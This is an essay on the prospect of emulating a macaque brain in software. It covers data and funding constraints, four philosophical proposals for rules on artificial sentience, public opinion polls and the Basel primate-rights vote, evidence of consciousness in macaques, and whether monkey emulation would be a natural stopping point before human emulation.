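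Recordings are much harder to replace. Modellers can reuse old ones, as did the Japanese group, which built its model from public recordings of four macaques. But laboratories made the existing recordings for other purposes, from a tiny fraction of the neurons, and none comes with a complete wiring map of the same brain. Recording and mapping the same macaque, as researchers are doing with a larval zebrafish, requires surgery on a living monkey, and probably on quite a few before the method works.

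The American cuts have probably done little to slow emulation so far. The CDC kept its macaques for research on infections, and The Transmitter puts federally funded neuroscience at the Oregon centre at a little over $7.5 million, which is trivial next to the tens of billions that an emulated macaque might cost. A team in Beijing already holds the record for recording single neurons in a macaque. Losing expertise would matter more. It takes years to learn how to keep an implant working in a monkey's brain, and young scientists at the Oregon centre are now wondering whether to take jobs elsewhere.

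American policy favours computer models. The Transmitter's *What if nonhuman primate research goes away?* (2026) lists computational modelling and organoids among the "new approach methodologies" that the government wants to use instead of animals. Taken at face value, this encourages emulation, as does the European duty to replace animals. An official who wanted to stop experiments on monkeys because monkeys suffer could end up funding an emulation that suffers in the same way.

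Little of the money is likely to reach emulation. Predicting whether a drug damages the liver requires a model of the liver, and even brain researchers can usually manage with a simulation of a few regions. NIH also says it wants methods based on humans. An emulated macaque would not qualify, so the policy gives American teams a reason to model human brains instead.

Any such model also has to be validated against a living brain. Defending the Oregon centre's new role, Elnahal argued that finding out whether a model predicts what happens in a living system is itself a scientific problem and requires people who know the animals. Cutting monkey research before building a macaque emulation is therefore the wrong order. A government would be eager to use the model, but the team would have few new recordings to test it against unless it could get them from Shanghai or Beijing.

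## What proposed rules against artificial sentience would say about an emulated monkey

Laws on animal experiments would not protect an emulated macaque, because a running program is not a live animal. Protecting the emulation itself would require another kind of rule, and four proposals are detailed enough to apply to this case. The philosophers Thomas Metzinger, Anders Sandberg and Jonathan Birch each wrote one, and Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas wrote the fourth.

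A laboratory could build at least three quite different things and call each of them a macaque model:

- a patch of visual cortex covering one square millimetre, with about 130,000 neurons wired as in one real animal and connected to nothing else;
- a "bodiless brain" of 6.4 billion point neurons of various types, wired from a complete synapse-level map, but without neuromodulators, learning or a body;
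- a full emulation, with more realistic neurons, neuromodulators and learning, and a virtual body that can eat, climb and get hurt.

The patch is smaller than existing cortex models. The bodiless brain would just about meet the minimal standard for an emulation, and the full emulation is close to what Schons calls biologically faithful.

### Could software feel what a macaque feels?

All four proposals would be pointless if software could not feel anything. One reason to think it could is that an emulation would have essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain, as Sandberg says in Cision's press release *Can software suffer?*. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Tyler Bancroft's further argument that brain cells are physical systems, so mathematics can describe them to any desired precision and a computer can solve the equations.

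This shows at most that a computer could reproduce the activity of a macaque's brain. Concluding that the emulation would feel anything also requires computational functionalism, the thesis that running the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) call it a mainstream view among philosophers of mind, though not a consensus.

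Opponents think that the brain's biology matters. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that diffuse electrical patterns across the brain may explain part of the character of experience, and that these patterns depend on what the brain is made of. Eric Mandelbaum suggests that the exchange of information between electrical and chemical forms might be essential. Chomanski points out that an emulation would then have to copy the brain in much finer detail, perhaps below the level of the neuron. Anil Seth goes further, arguing in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

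These objections count most against the bodiless brain, whose point neurons leave out nearly everything that Godfrey-Smith and Mandelbaum consider important. A full emulation could include more of it, and even Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Mark Solms would look for a system that maintains itself and has several needs, none of which can substitute for another. A virtual macaque that had to weigh hunger against fear might qualify.

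Watching the emulation would not settle the dispute. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) worries about a "gaming problem", in which AI systems trained on human writing can describe pain convincingly because they learned from so many descriptions that people found convincing. He thinks neuron-by-neuron emulations of animals don't have this problem, so evidence that would persuade us in the animal should also persuade us in the emulation.

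Birch is right that an emulated macaque would not have learned from books how to seem hurt. But its builders might have tuned it until it flinched like a monkey, in which case its flinching would be weak evidence of pain. Even without such tuning, if Seth is right, a perfect emulation would flinch and scream because it reproduces the causes of that behaviour, yet it would feel nothing. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that reasoning alone won't resolve the question, and that it may take an emulated human who can be asked about pain. An emulated macaque couldn't answer such questions, and a sceptic might doubt the emulated human's answers.

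There is little doubt that the original macaque is sentient. *The edge of sentience in animals*, a blog post on Birch's book, lists the scientific positions he recognises and the brain structures each requires for sentience. Even the strictest position, which limits sentience to primates, includes macaques. Doubts about an emulated macaque therefore concern only the software, whereas an emulated fly would also raise doubts about whether the fly itself is sentient.

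The four proposals require only a serious chance that software can be sentient. Sceptics deny that it can be, and they may be right. Lori Marino, for example, titled her reply to Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) *AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient*.

### Laws on personhood and laws on building

American state legislators have taken more interest in the legal status of AI than in whether anyone should build sentient AI. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to both artificial intelligence and animals. An emulated macaque could therefore not be a legal person in these states, whether a court regarded it as software or as a monkey. A state could protect emulated monkeys, or forbid anyone to build them, without making them persons. Living macaques are not legal persons either, and laboratories still have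 to follow welfare rules when they operate on them.

House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, proposed to declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. Declaring them nonsentient could do more to prevent protection than denying them personhood, because officials would struggle to restrict a model on the ground that it might suffer if the legislature had already declared that it couldn't.

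None of these measures limits what a laboratory may build. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some systems to protect people from practices such as manipulation and social scoring, but it exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 created a committee to examine whether government policy takes account of the welfare of sentient animals. Ministers can extend the Act to more invertebrates, but not to software.

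When Butlin and Lappas published their principles in early 2025, they treated a legal ban on building sentient systems as still to come. Some countries may already restrict such work, however, through the terms of research grants or ethics codes.

### A ban until 2050

Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, makes the most sweeping demand. His paper *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. The ban would cover even pleasant consciousness, although his aim is to prevent suffering. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irrevocable increase in suffering without very good reasons. Nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness or suffering, and conscious machines may one day far outnumber people.

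Metzinger also wants research into what suffering is, which might justify lifting the ban early or extending it. He admits that this research could itself lead to the first artificial suffering. As a start, he offers four conditions that any system must meet in order to suffer:

- it is conscious;
- it has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a pain as its own;
- it can have states that it wants to end;
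- it experiences those states as simply real, and can't step back and see them as products of its own processing.

Blocking any one of these would prevent suffering, and Metzinger hopes that someone might design conscious machines without a sense of self. A team emulating a monkey can't easily do this, because if it removed the monkey's sense of self, it would no longer be copying the monkey's brain.

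*Artificial Suffering* doesn't mention brain emulation or primates, but Chomanski notes that arguments like Metzinger's apply to every method of creating artificial consciousness. Based on dates extrapolated from Schons's roadmap, an emulated macaque might arrive about seven years before the proposed ban expired. With Schons's allowance for setbacks, it would arrive at least ten years after the ban expired, unless governments had extended the ban.

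Metzinger doesn't say who would enforce the ban, and he has little faith in the obvious candidates. He served from 2018 to 2020 on an expert group that wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. He reports that the group removed artificial suffering from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought discussing long-term risks would hurt their marketing. He concludes that the main responsibility falls on researchers. A voluntary halt would depend on nearly all of them agreeing. The word "knowingly" also leaves a gap, because a team convinced that software can't feel would not be knowingly risking anything.

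Chomanski fears that outlawing emulations would help unscrupulous people run a black market in them. But he observes that building one would be hard to hide because it would take so much money and so many staff. This seems right for a macaque, whose wiring map alone would cost billions of dollars. Copying a finished model would be far easier to hide, so governments would have a better chance of enforcing a ban before the first emulation existed than after.

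A ban would also forgo any benefits of the emulations. An emulated macaque might help researchers understand brain diseases, and Live Science mentions the hope that virtual animals could replace real ones in laboratories. Metzinger thinks preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, but curing diseases and sparing living monkeys both prevent suffering, so he can't dismiss these benefits on that ground. He could answer that software is easy to copy, so the emulations might greatly outnumber the animals they spare. For macaques this looks unlikely soon. Each emulation would need 1,500 GPUs, so running as many as there are research monkeys in the United States would take about 135 million. His answer works better for smaller brains, since a simple mouse model would need only about 20 GPUs.

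Butlin and Lappas reject the moratorium for a different reason. They fear that companies pursuing more capable AI will create conscious systems by accident, and that authorities won't recognise them if nobody has studied the subject. They cite Perceiver, an AI architecture whose designers unintentionally reproduced parts of a "global workspace", a mechanism for sharing information across a system that one leading theory identifies with consciousness. This is a good reason not to stop all research on AI consciousness, but it does little to justify allowing an emulated macaque, since nobody will emulate the animal's 6.4 billion neurons by accident.

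*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) disputes the argument itself and calls Metzinger's case, as he formulates it, a category error.

### Treating the emulation like the monkey

Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asks for much less. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for judging how people treat virtual animals. As quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the principle is to assume that an emulation could have "the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. It applies as soon as someone has emulated an animal, without anyone having to detect sentience first. The principle was designed for brain emulations and covers monkeys in the same way as any other animal.

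Good evidence against sentience would remove the duty. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg gives the example of a model whose internal electrical activity doesn't look like the real animal's. He is more hesitant about a model that has the equivalent of an epileptic seizure. He thinks such a model is probably not conscious but close enough to be worrying.

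Sandberg doesn't want to stop the experiments. He suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out the signals that correspond to pain, which could work better than any drug given to a living monkey. Neither method would help a team that wanted to study pain, and a macaque can also suffer from fear or isolation.

The principle would extend the ape bans' distinction between monkeys and apes to emulations. A European laboratory that followed it could experiment on an emulated macaque on much the same terms as on a living one, but could do almost nothing harmful to an emulated chimpanzee.

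The analogy is less helpful when researchers do things to software that nobody can do to an animal. Modellers usually run a model many times while they tune it. Tuning one emulation could use thousands of monkeys if every run counts as a new one, but just one if only the saved file counts. The higher count would look terrible to an ethics committee that tries to reduce the number of animals in each study. BioEdge asks whether an emulation dies when identical copies survive, and Sandberg told Live Science that a restored backup suffers a kind of partial death, losing only the memories since its last save.

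Chomanski considers extending animal welfare law to emulated animals. In the United States this would mean the Animal Welfare Act, which covers monkeys but excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. If Congress kept the same exclusions for software, the Act would protect an emulated macaque but not an emulated mouse. Chomanski doubts the Act protects animals well even now, and cites scholars who say officials under-enforce it. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of an abused emulation and keep part of the damages. This would give them a reason to look for abuse but also, as he admits, a financial interest in abuse occurring.

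### Sentience candidates and licences

Birch asks whether a system is a "sentience candidate" rather than whether it is sentient. A system is a candidate if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient, which decision-makers would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to work out what might harm it and design precautions. A system that doesn't qualify, but might after more research, is an "investigation priority" if human activity affects it in ways that could matter.

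Being a sentience candidate obliges people to consider which precautions would be proportionate, but it does not automatically lead to a ban. Birch would have a citizens' panel or similar democratic body judge whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. A ban on emulating macaques might be hard to defend as consistent in a country that still allowed experiments on real ones.

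For AI, Birch proposes licensing companies that try to create sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of creating one. Licensed companies would have to sign up to a code of good practice that includes transparency. Taken literally, the proposal covers only companies and so leaves out the universities and state institutes that do most of the brain mapping, although he would presumably be happy to include them. He also thinks rules should be made ahead of the technology and take account of where it may credibly go. A government that followed this advice would set up licences for macaque emulation well before anyone had a wiring map of a macaque brain.

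One of Birch's proposals gives emulated animal brains as an example of systems that might be sentient without being very intelligent. *The edge of sentience in AI*, from the same blog, recounts how the subject became real for him when he heard about OpenWorm, a project to emulate the worm *C. elegans*. Someone had loaded a version into a Lego robot, which then moved like a worm.

He doesn't single out monkeys, though. His scheme counts all adult vertebrates and adult insects as sentience candidates, and he warns against using intelligence or brain size as a guide. A faithful emulation of a fly would probably call for precautions too, so this framework would start to apply long before anyone emulated a macaque.

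### Principles that laboratories adopt for themselves

Butlin and Lappas wrote their five principles for organisations that study AI consciousness or build advanced AI. (Lappas is affiliated with Conscium, a London company that also funded Butlin's work on the paper.) The principles mention neither brain emulation nor primates. Their main restriction is that an organisation should develop conscious AI only if doing so contributes significantly to preventing the mistreatment of such systems, or to understanding the risks and benefits of consciousness in them. The organisation must also have effective ways to limit suffering.

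The other principles concern how the work proceeds. Organisations should move only gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, and consult outside experts as they go. They should share what they learn, except information that would let irresponsible people build conscious systems and mistreat them. In public, they should avoid overconfidence in either direction.

A team emulating a macaque would find the limit on sharing difficult to follow. Under it, a team that believed its model was conscious should generally keep the full technical details from the public. But much of the information needed to build the model is in the brain map, and the mapping programmes plan to put their data in open databases.

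The principles would be voluntary at first. Butlin and Lappas want organisations to commit to them publicly, hire independent auditors and appoint non-executive directors to oversee compliance, and they say funders could require the same. They concede that this may fail where the incentives to misbehave are strong, and expect that laws will be needed, either to prohibit conscious AI or to protect it. Funders may give the principles more force over an emulated macaque than their voluntary status suggests, because few sponsors could pay for one and any of them could insist on the principles.

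### How the answers differ

| Proposal | Patch of visual cortex | Bodiless brain | Full emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger | Probably allowed | Banned until 2050 if the builders know the risk | Banned until 2050 |
| Sandberg | Treated like isolated tissue | Treated like a macaque, unless its activity is clearly unlike one's | Treated like a macaque |
| Birch | Probably not a sentience candidate | Depends on whether its brainstem works; licence needed either way | Sentience candidate: licence, ethical review, perhaps a ban |
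| Butlin and Lappas | Allowed, and a sensible place to start | Only to learn about AI consciousness, with safeguards | The same, and only after simpler systems |

Under all four proposals, a laboratory could probably build the patch. Its nearest biological equivalent is a brain organoid, and Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, is sceptical that current organoids are sentient. He reasons that a brain-dead human is generally agreed not to be sentient, and that current organoids lack a working brainstem, the part at the base of the brain that regulates wakefulness. The patch lacks one too. It also has no body or self to represent, so by Metzinger's conditions it can't suffer. But Metzinger's ban also covers consciousness without suffering, and some neuroscientists think feedback within the visual cortex is enough for visual experience. If they are right, the ban,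 read strictly, would cover the patch.

The proposals differ most on the bodiless brain. For organoids, Birch counts a brainstem as working if it regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles, and he would accept an artificial equivalent. The bodiless brain has all the brainstem's neurons but none of the neuromodulators that normally drive those cycles, so it might never wake up in this sense, which researchers could check by running it. Metzinger would be harder to satisfy. He thinks a sense of owning one's experiences is grounded in having a body, but he also discusses dreams in which people have no body, so leaving out the body would not make the model safe.

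For Sandberg, the bodiless brain's status would depend on how closely its activity matched a real macaque's. Only recordings from living monkeys could show this, and without them he would protect the model by default. The default makes sense for crude models, because an inaccurate copy might still suffer. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* quotes an argument that the first conscious machines could resemble severely impaired infants, who would experience their own defects and have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. But if evidence showed that a model's activity was abnormal, the model could lose its protection under Sandberg's principle just when something was going badly wrong for it.

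The purpose of the work starts to matter with the full emulation. Suppose a team wants to test a dementia drug on it. Sandberg would allow this if the same test on a living macaque were acceptable, and Birch would ask a panel. Butlin and Lappas would refuse for now, because under their principles a medical benefit alone doesn't justify creating a conscious system. This is nearly the opposite of European animal law, which accepts medical benefit as a reason for harming a monkey.

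If the team instead wanted only to find out whether emulated monkeys can feel pain, Butlin and Lappas might approve, with safeguards and after similar work on simpler animals. Metzinger would forbid building the emulation, even though he also wants to know the answer.

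## The case that an emulated monkey would be the stopping point, and the case against

None of the four proposals for rules on artificial sentience singles out monkeys, so the case for a halt at the monkey depends mostly on predictions about what people will object to and who will pay. It has four premises:

1. Rules against a line of research take hold when people see its subjects as like themselves.
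2. An emulated monkey would be the first brain emulation that most people saw in this way.
3. Very few funders could pay for one, so the work would end if a handful of them refused.
4. Anyone who wants to emulate a human has to emulate a monkey first.

Monkeys' likeness to humans would give people a motive to intervene, and the shortage of funders would make intervention practical. If emulating a human brain depends on emulating a monkey brain first, stopping the monkey work would stop human emulation too. The argument also assumes that no rule has already ended the work at a smaller animal.

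### Monkeys and mice in opinion polls

People object more to experiments on monkeys than to the same experiments on mice. An old poll by the British firm MORI, excerpted in Faunalytics' *Attitudes Towards Experimentation On Live Animals*, covered both species and several kinds of research. *A survey on the use of mice, pigs, dogs and monkeys* used similar questions in Spain, and *How University Students Evaluate the Use of Laboratory Animals* (2026) covered students' views on a long list of species. For Britain in 2016, Ipsos' *Public attitudes to animal research infographic 2016* (2016) gives the figure for mice, and *Public attitudes to animal research in 2016* gives the figure for monkeys.

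| People asked, and purpose of the research | Accept mice | Accept monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| MORI poll: a drug for childhood leukaemia | 65% | 52% |
| MORI poll: an AIDS vaccine | 56% | 44% |
| MORI poll: a new painkiller | 47% | 35% |
| Spaniards who had never worked with laboratory animals: human health | over 50% | under 40% |
| University students, 2026: human health | 48% | 37% |
| British adults, 2016: medical research | 47% | under 20% |

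Apart from the British result of 2016, which may be an outlier because people picked acceptable species from a list, support is around 12 points lower for experiments on monkeys than on mice, a loss of roughly one person in eight. About twice as many people reject all animal experiments, including 28% in the British survey and 25% of Americans in Ipsos' *Public Release Survey Findings and Methodology* (2026), a poll for a group that supports animal research. In Spain, the answers for mice and monkeys had a correlation of 0.72, so people's answers about both species depended heavily on their general attitude to animal research.

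The purpose of an experiment affects public support at least as much as the species used. In the MORI poll, support for using mice was 18 points lower for the painkiller than for the leukaemia drug. When an experiment aimed only to study hearing and caused any suffering, 61% opposed using mice and 75% opposed using monkeys. A team that emulated a macaque out of curiosity would probably face much more opposition than one that promised a treatment for dementia.

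Likeness to humans is also a doubtful explanation for the gap. Among the students, 37% accepted experiments on monkeys, 36% on cows and on horses, 31% on cats and 30% on dogs. If people mainly protected animals that resemble them, far fewer students should have accepted experiments on monkeys than on the other animals. People seem to care at least as much about animals they live with. Nobody seems to be planning to emulate a dog, but on this evidence an emulated dog might cause more outrage than an emulated macaque.

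These polls concern living animals, and someone who objects to electrodes in a macaque's skull may not object to a program. Recognition would also depend on how the emulation was presented. A brain model without a body produces tables of spikes and has no face to recognise, so an emulated mouse that squealed and limped across a screen could easily upset more people. Some viewers of the fruit fly demonstrations in September 2026 were already uneasy about what they saw.

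Attitudes may be quite different by the time anyone could emulate a macaque. Rise for Animals cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who find medical testing on animals morally acceptable fell from 65% in 2001 to 47% in 2025. If the share kept falling at that rate, it would be about a third in 2043, the rough date for a macaque emulation extrapolated from Schons's roadmap. But falling support for animal experiments in general would also make a rule at the mouse stage more likely.

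A halt also doesn't need majority support. Faunalytics' *U.S. Public Opinion Of Chimpanzee Research* found that 61% of men and 40% of women supported research on chimpanzees, so Americans were about evenly divided, yet the research ended. Support for monkey research is similar. Washington National Primate Research Center's *Survey* found that 55% of Americans consider it acceptable, though the centre has an interest in the answer and some of the questions followed messages about ethical oversight. Polls may be a poor guide to what officials and funders will do.

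### The Basel vote on primate rights

Voters have once decided directly whether monkeys should get special protection because they resemble humans. On 13 February 2022 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt voted on a constitutional amendment that would give non-human primates a right to life and to bodily and mental integrity. The proposal covered monkeys and lemurs as well as apes, a group of 300 to 500 species. Campaigners had collected 3,080 valid signatures, and the cantonal parliament had opposed the proposal by 55 votes to 25.

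Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Darüber stimmen wir am 13. Februar 2022 ab* (2022), the booklet sent to voters, gives both sides' arguments. The campaigners argued that primates are our close relatives, that they have families, friendships and a sense of self, and that we can understand them well because they resemble us. The cantonal government replied that rights for primates would blur the line between humans and animals and dilute human rights. Both sides thus drew on likeness, which complicates the premise that likeness leads people to support rules.

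The proposal lost, with 25.26% in favour and 74.74% against on a turnout of 51%, according to Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Kantonale Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022* (2022). *Swiss reject ban on animal testing in referendum* (Revill, 2022) reports that Swiss voters as a whole rejected a ban on all experiments on animals and people the same day, with 21% in favour. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from a single, mostly urban canton. Still, a proposal that favoured primates did only slightly better in Basel than a far more drastic one did nationally.

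The defeat is striking because the amendment would have changed so little in practice. Switzerland's federal court had ruled that the rights would bind mainly the canton and its municipalities, which kept no primates. Nobody had experimented on primates in Basel for years, and local companies no longer kept any. New Zealand's parliament passed its restriction on ape research under similar conditions. But a constitutional right goes further than a limit on research, and many who voted no may have been thinking of the zoo or of Basel's drug industry. The vote is good evidence against wide support for primate rights, but weaker evidence about support for a ban on emulating primates.

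### Surveys on banning sentient AI

Americans support banning sentient AI much more than the people of Basel supported protecting monkeys. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report the newest wave, from late 2024, of repeated public surveys by the Sentience Institute, an American research group. In a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. These percentages exclude anyone who answered "no opinion".

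In a second sample, recruited through the platform Prolific, the figure was 57%. Its members knew more about AI, and 64% had talked to a robot or an AI, compared with 29% in the representative sample. Exposure to AI explained part of the difference in the two groups' caution about artificial sentience. Far more Americans have talked to a chatbot since 2024, which could reduce support for a ban, though support has risen in each wave so far.

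Most respondents were probably thinking of chatbots and robots, since 17% believed that sentient AI already existed. The question names no species and does not mention brain emulation. A law with the same wording would apply to the first emulation that officials thought might be sentient, which could well be a mouse or even a fly. So the kind of rule with the most public support gives little reason to expect that emulation would stop at the monkey in particular.

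*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 70% supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI, while 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers. If people were worried about likeness to humans, one would expect uploading to worry them more. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because people can oppose something without wanting it banned, and they may have imagined a volunteer who agreed to the upload. A monkey can't agree, which might be one reason to refuse to emulate monkeys but allow the emulation of humans.

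### What macaque experiments show about consciousness

Another argument that the monkey would be the stopping point is that the evidence of consciousness is better for macaques than for almost any other animal. Macaques can learn to report what they see, so researchers can compare what reaches the animal's eyes with what it reports.

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can point to objects there when asked to guess. This is called blindsight. In *Blindsight in monkeys* (1995), Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested macaques whose primary visual cortex had been surgically removed on one side. When every trial included a light, the monkeys touched its position accurately, even in the affected half of their visual field. When the researchers added trials with no light and a separate response for "nothing there", the monkeys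 gave that response to lights in the affected half that they had easily located before. Like the human patients, they seemed to use visual information without being aware of seeing anything.

Binocular rivalry lets researchers study changes in what a subject with a healthy brain sees while the stimulus stays the same. If each eye receives a different picture, a person usually sees one for a few seconds, then the other. The neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues trained macaques to report these switches with levers while they recorded from single neurons. They also included trials where the picture actually changed, to check that the monkeys were reporting what they saw. In the first visual areas of the cortex, only about a fifth of the neurons changed their firing with the reported picture. David Sheinberg and Logothetis found in 1997 that about 90% did so in the inferior temporal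 cortex, which helps to recognise objects.

Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues (2020), in *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, studied wakefulness. They kept macaques under a steady dose of anaesthetic and passed a current through the central lateral thalamus, a small region deep in the brain. When the current pulsed 50 times a second, the animals opened their eyes, moved and responded to touch. When it stopped, they soon went under again. The stimulation also restored patterns of activity typical of waking in the thalamus, the layers of the cortex and the interactions between them.

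These experiments make it hard to deny that macaques have something like our distinction between conscious and unconscious processing. A sceptic can object that pressing a "nothing there" button only shows how the animal classifies a light, which requires no experience, but the same objection applies to a human patient who says "I saw nothing". It therefore counts against nearly all the evidence for anyone else's consciousness. More seriously, none of the experiments concerns suffering. The blindsight and rivalry studies are about vision, and an animal could have rich visual experience but little capacity for suffering, or the reverse.

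The experiments also separate monkeys from smaller animals less clearly than one might hope. Michael Alkire and colleagues had already roused anaesthetised rats in 2007 by injecting nicotine into a neighbouring part of the thalamus. The first standard scale for reading pain in an animal's face, published by Dale Langford and colleagues in 2010, was for mice. The evidence of visual awareness is stronger for macaques partly because they are easier to train to report what they see.

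A team with an emulated macaque could repeat all three experiments on it. The team could, for example, delete the primary visual cortex in software and see whether the model also pressed the "nothing there" button. This would test the model's accuracy, but not whether it felt anything.

### The New York Declaration

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness at New York University. Jonathan Birch, who proposed licences for work on possibly sentient systems, organised it with the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jeff Sebo. About 40 researchers signed at first, and several hundred more have since.

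The Declaration states that there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, octopuses and crabs. It also states that where such a possibility exists, ignoring that possibility in decisions that affect the animal is irresponsible.

The Declaration puts mice and monkeys in the same group, since both are mammals. Someone who accepts it, and thinks an accurate emulation would share the original animal's experiences, has no reason to wait for an emulated monkey before asking for rules. They should already be worried about an emulated mouse, and should take some precautions with an emulated fly. The Declaration allows that animals may differ in the richness of their experience, so a person could still care more about a macaque and want stricter rules for it,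 but that wouldn't justify having no rules for the mouse.

The Declaration has no legal force, and its signatories are likely to be more concerned about animals than most scientists are. American officials have long known that mice feel pain, yet the Animal Welfare Act still excludes the mice that laboratories use most. Whether emulation would stop at the monkey therefore depends a lot on whether rule-makers follow the reasoning of the Declaration or that of the Act. If they follow the Declaration, emulation would stop earlier, at the mouse, but if they follow the Act, the monkey has a good chance of being the stopping point.

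### Whether a few funders could end it

The premise about funders is right about the cost. By rough estimates, emulating a macaque would cost $20–64 billion, which only a few governments, large technology companies and very rich individuals could afford. The NIH ended most American chimpanzee research largely by refusing to pay for it, but it controlled a much larger share of that field than any single body would have of macaque emulation.

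However, having few possible funders only helps to stop the work if all of them refuse, and they answer to different governments and shareholders. Decisions in Washington or Brussels do not bind the Chinese state, which is among the most likely sponsors of a primate project. If all but one decline, the work goes ahead with less competition.

If governments turned the project down because of its cost but mentioned ethics, an outside observer might find it hard to tell whether the cost or an ethical rule had stopped the work. Observers could test this later by looking at what happened when the price fell.

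A mouse emulation, at about $1 billion, also has few potential funders. Having few funders makes a rule easier to enforce at either stage, so it is only a modest reason to stop at the monkey rather than the mouse. It is an even weaker reason to choose between the monkey and the human, because their costs are proportionally closer.

### Whether the way to a human emulation leads through a monkey

A cautious team would have good reason to make its mistakes on a monkey before emulating a human. Mapping destroys the brain, so if the team found afterwards that it had failed to record some important molecule, it could not scan the same brain again. A human donor who had hoped to continue as an emulation would have lost the chance.

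Emulating a mouse brain might not be enough practice for emulating a human one. Mount Sinai's *The Crucial Importance of Nonhuman Primates to Understand Human Brain Function* notes that parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in most neurological and psychiatric illness exist only in very rudimentary form in rodents. Mice and primates can differ even in the visual system, which researchers have studied for decades. The Transmitter reports that movements which increase activity in a mouse's visual cortex decrease it or have no effect in marmosets and macaques, so a modeller who relied on mice would get the effect of movement on human vision wrong.

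None of this makes emulating a monkey necessary, and Schons's roadmap goes straight from the mouse to the human. Builders could practise on part of a human brain, or on the whole brain of a donor who had agreed to the risk. They could check the result against recordings from surgical patients and ask the emulation what was wrong. Living monkeys would still provide recordings that no hospital could, but a team can use those recordings without emulating a monkey.

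Ethics committees might even prefer that researchers skip monkeys and emulate a human brain. At a workshop on genetically modified primates, summarised in the National Academies' *Transgenic Neuroscience Research* (2019), Joshua Gordon said that nobody should use monkeys for studies that would be easier and cheaper in humans. He was talking about live animals, but the same reasoning could favour emulating the brain of a consenting human donor over a monkey's.

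Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, described a related dilemma at the workshop. Scientists use animals because ethics limits what they may do to people, but as they engineer the animals to be more like people, the same limits begin to apply. The problem would be acute for an emulated macaque, because its value as practice for a human emulation depends on its resemblance to a human brain. This gives some support to the idea that rules get stricter as the subject becomes more like a human, but it also makes the monkey less attractive to build.

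### The questions that need monkeys

When the Institute of Medicine examined research on chimpanzees in 2011, it found substitutes for nearly all of it. A similar committee would have a much harder time with monkeys. For The Transmitter's *The neuroscience questions that need nonhuman primates* (2026), the journalist Alissa de Chassey asked 17 neuroscientists what might remain unanswered if support for the research kept falling. EARA's *Monkeys are essential in key areas of neuroscience* (2026), a summary from an association that promotes animal research, groups the answers into five areas:

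- **Vision.** Monkeys have forward-facing eyes and a fovea, the small patch of retina that people use for reading and recognising faces. Mice see a wide panorama.
- **Cognition.** The large prefrontal cortex of monkeys lets researchers ask which circuits are important for reasoning.
- **Movement.** Primates, including people, recover their motor skills poorly after a stroke, while rodents recover well. Nobody knows why.
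- **Social behaviour and emotion.** Monkeys form long-term relationships and can have states that resemble depression, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder.
- **Development and ageing.** Monkeys pass through stages like ours, but quickly enough for researchers to follow them.

Macaques and marmosets, for example, reproduce the core traits of autism better than mice can, according to The Transmitter's *Autism research involving monkeys contends with uphill battle* (2026).

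Research on recovery from stroke has no obvious substitute for monkeys, because researchers are trying to explain a difference between primates and rodents, and they can't give people strokes to study their recovery. There are reasons to discount the list a little. Everyone de Chassey asked had worked with primates, and a question that only monkeys can answer may not be worth the harm of answering it. But even a sceptical reviewer would probably accept a good part of the list.

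At the National Academies workshop, the psychiatrist Steven Hyman suggested an advisory committee for primate research, modelled on the one for chimpanzees. Jeffrey Kahn, who had chaired the chimpanzee committee, proposed that it set out what justifies using these animals and who should judge each study. John Morrison, director of the California primate centre, proposed his own conditions, including that the monkey be uniquely suited to the problem and that the work have a clear route to treatment. Monkeys would be uniquely suited to many of the projects on de Chassey's list, but some basic research might lack a clear route to treatment.

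The lack of substitutes makes a ban on research with living monkeys harder to pass, so the data for an emulation are likely to remain available somewhere. It also gives scientists a reason to want an emulated monkey for its own sake, which makes them less likely to skip it. According to EARA's summary, organoids and present computer models lack perception, bodily input and cognition. An accurate emulation of a macaque with a virtual body would have bodily input and behave as if it had perception and cognition. Researchers could also cause the same stroke a hundred times in identical brains.

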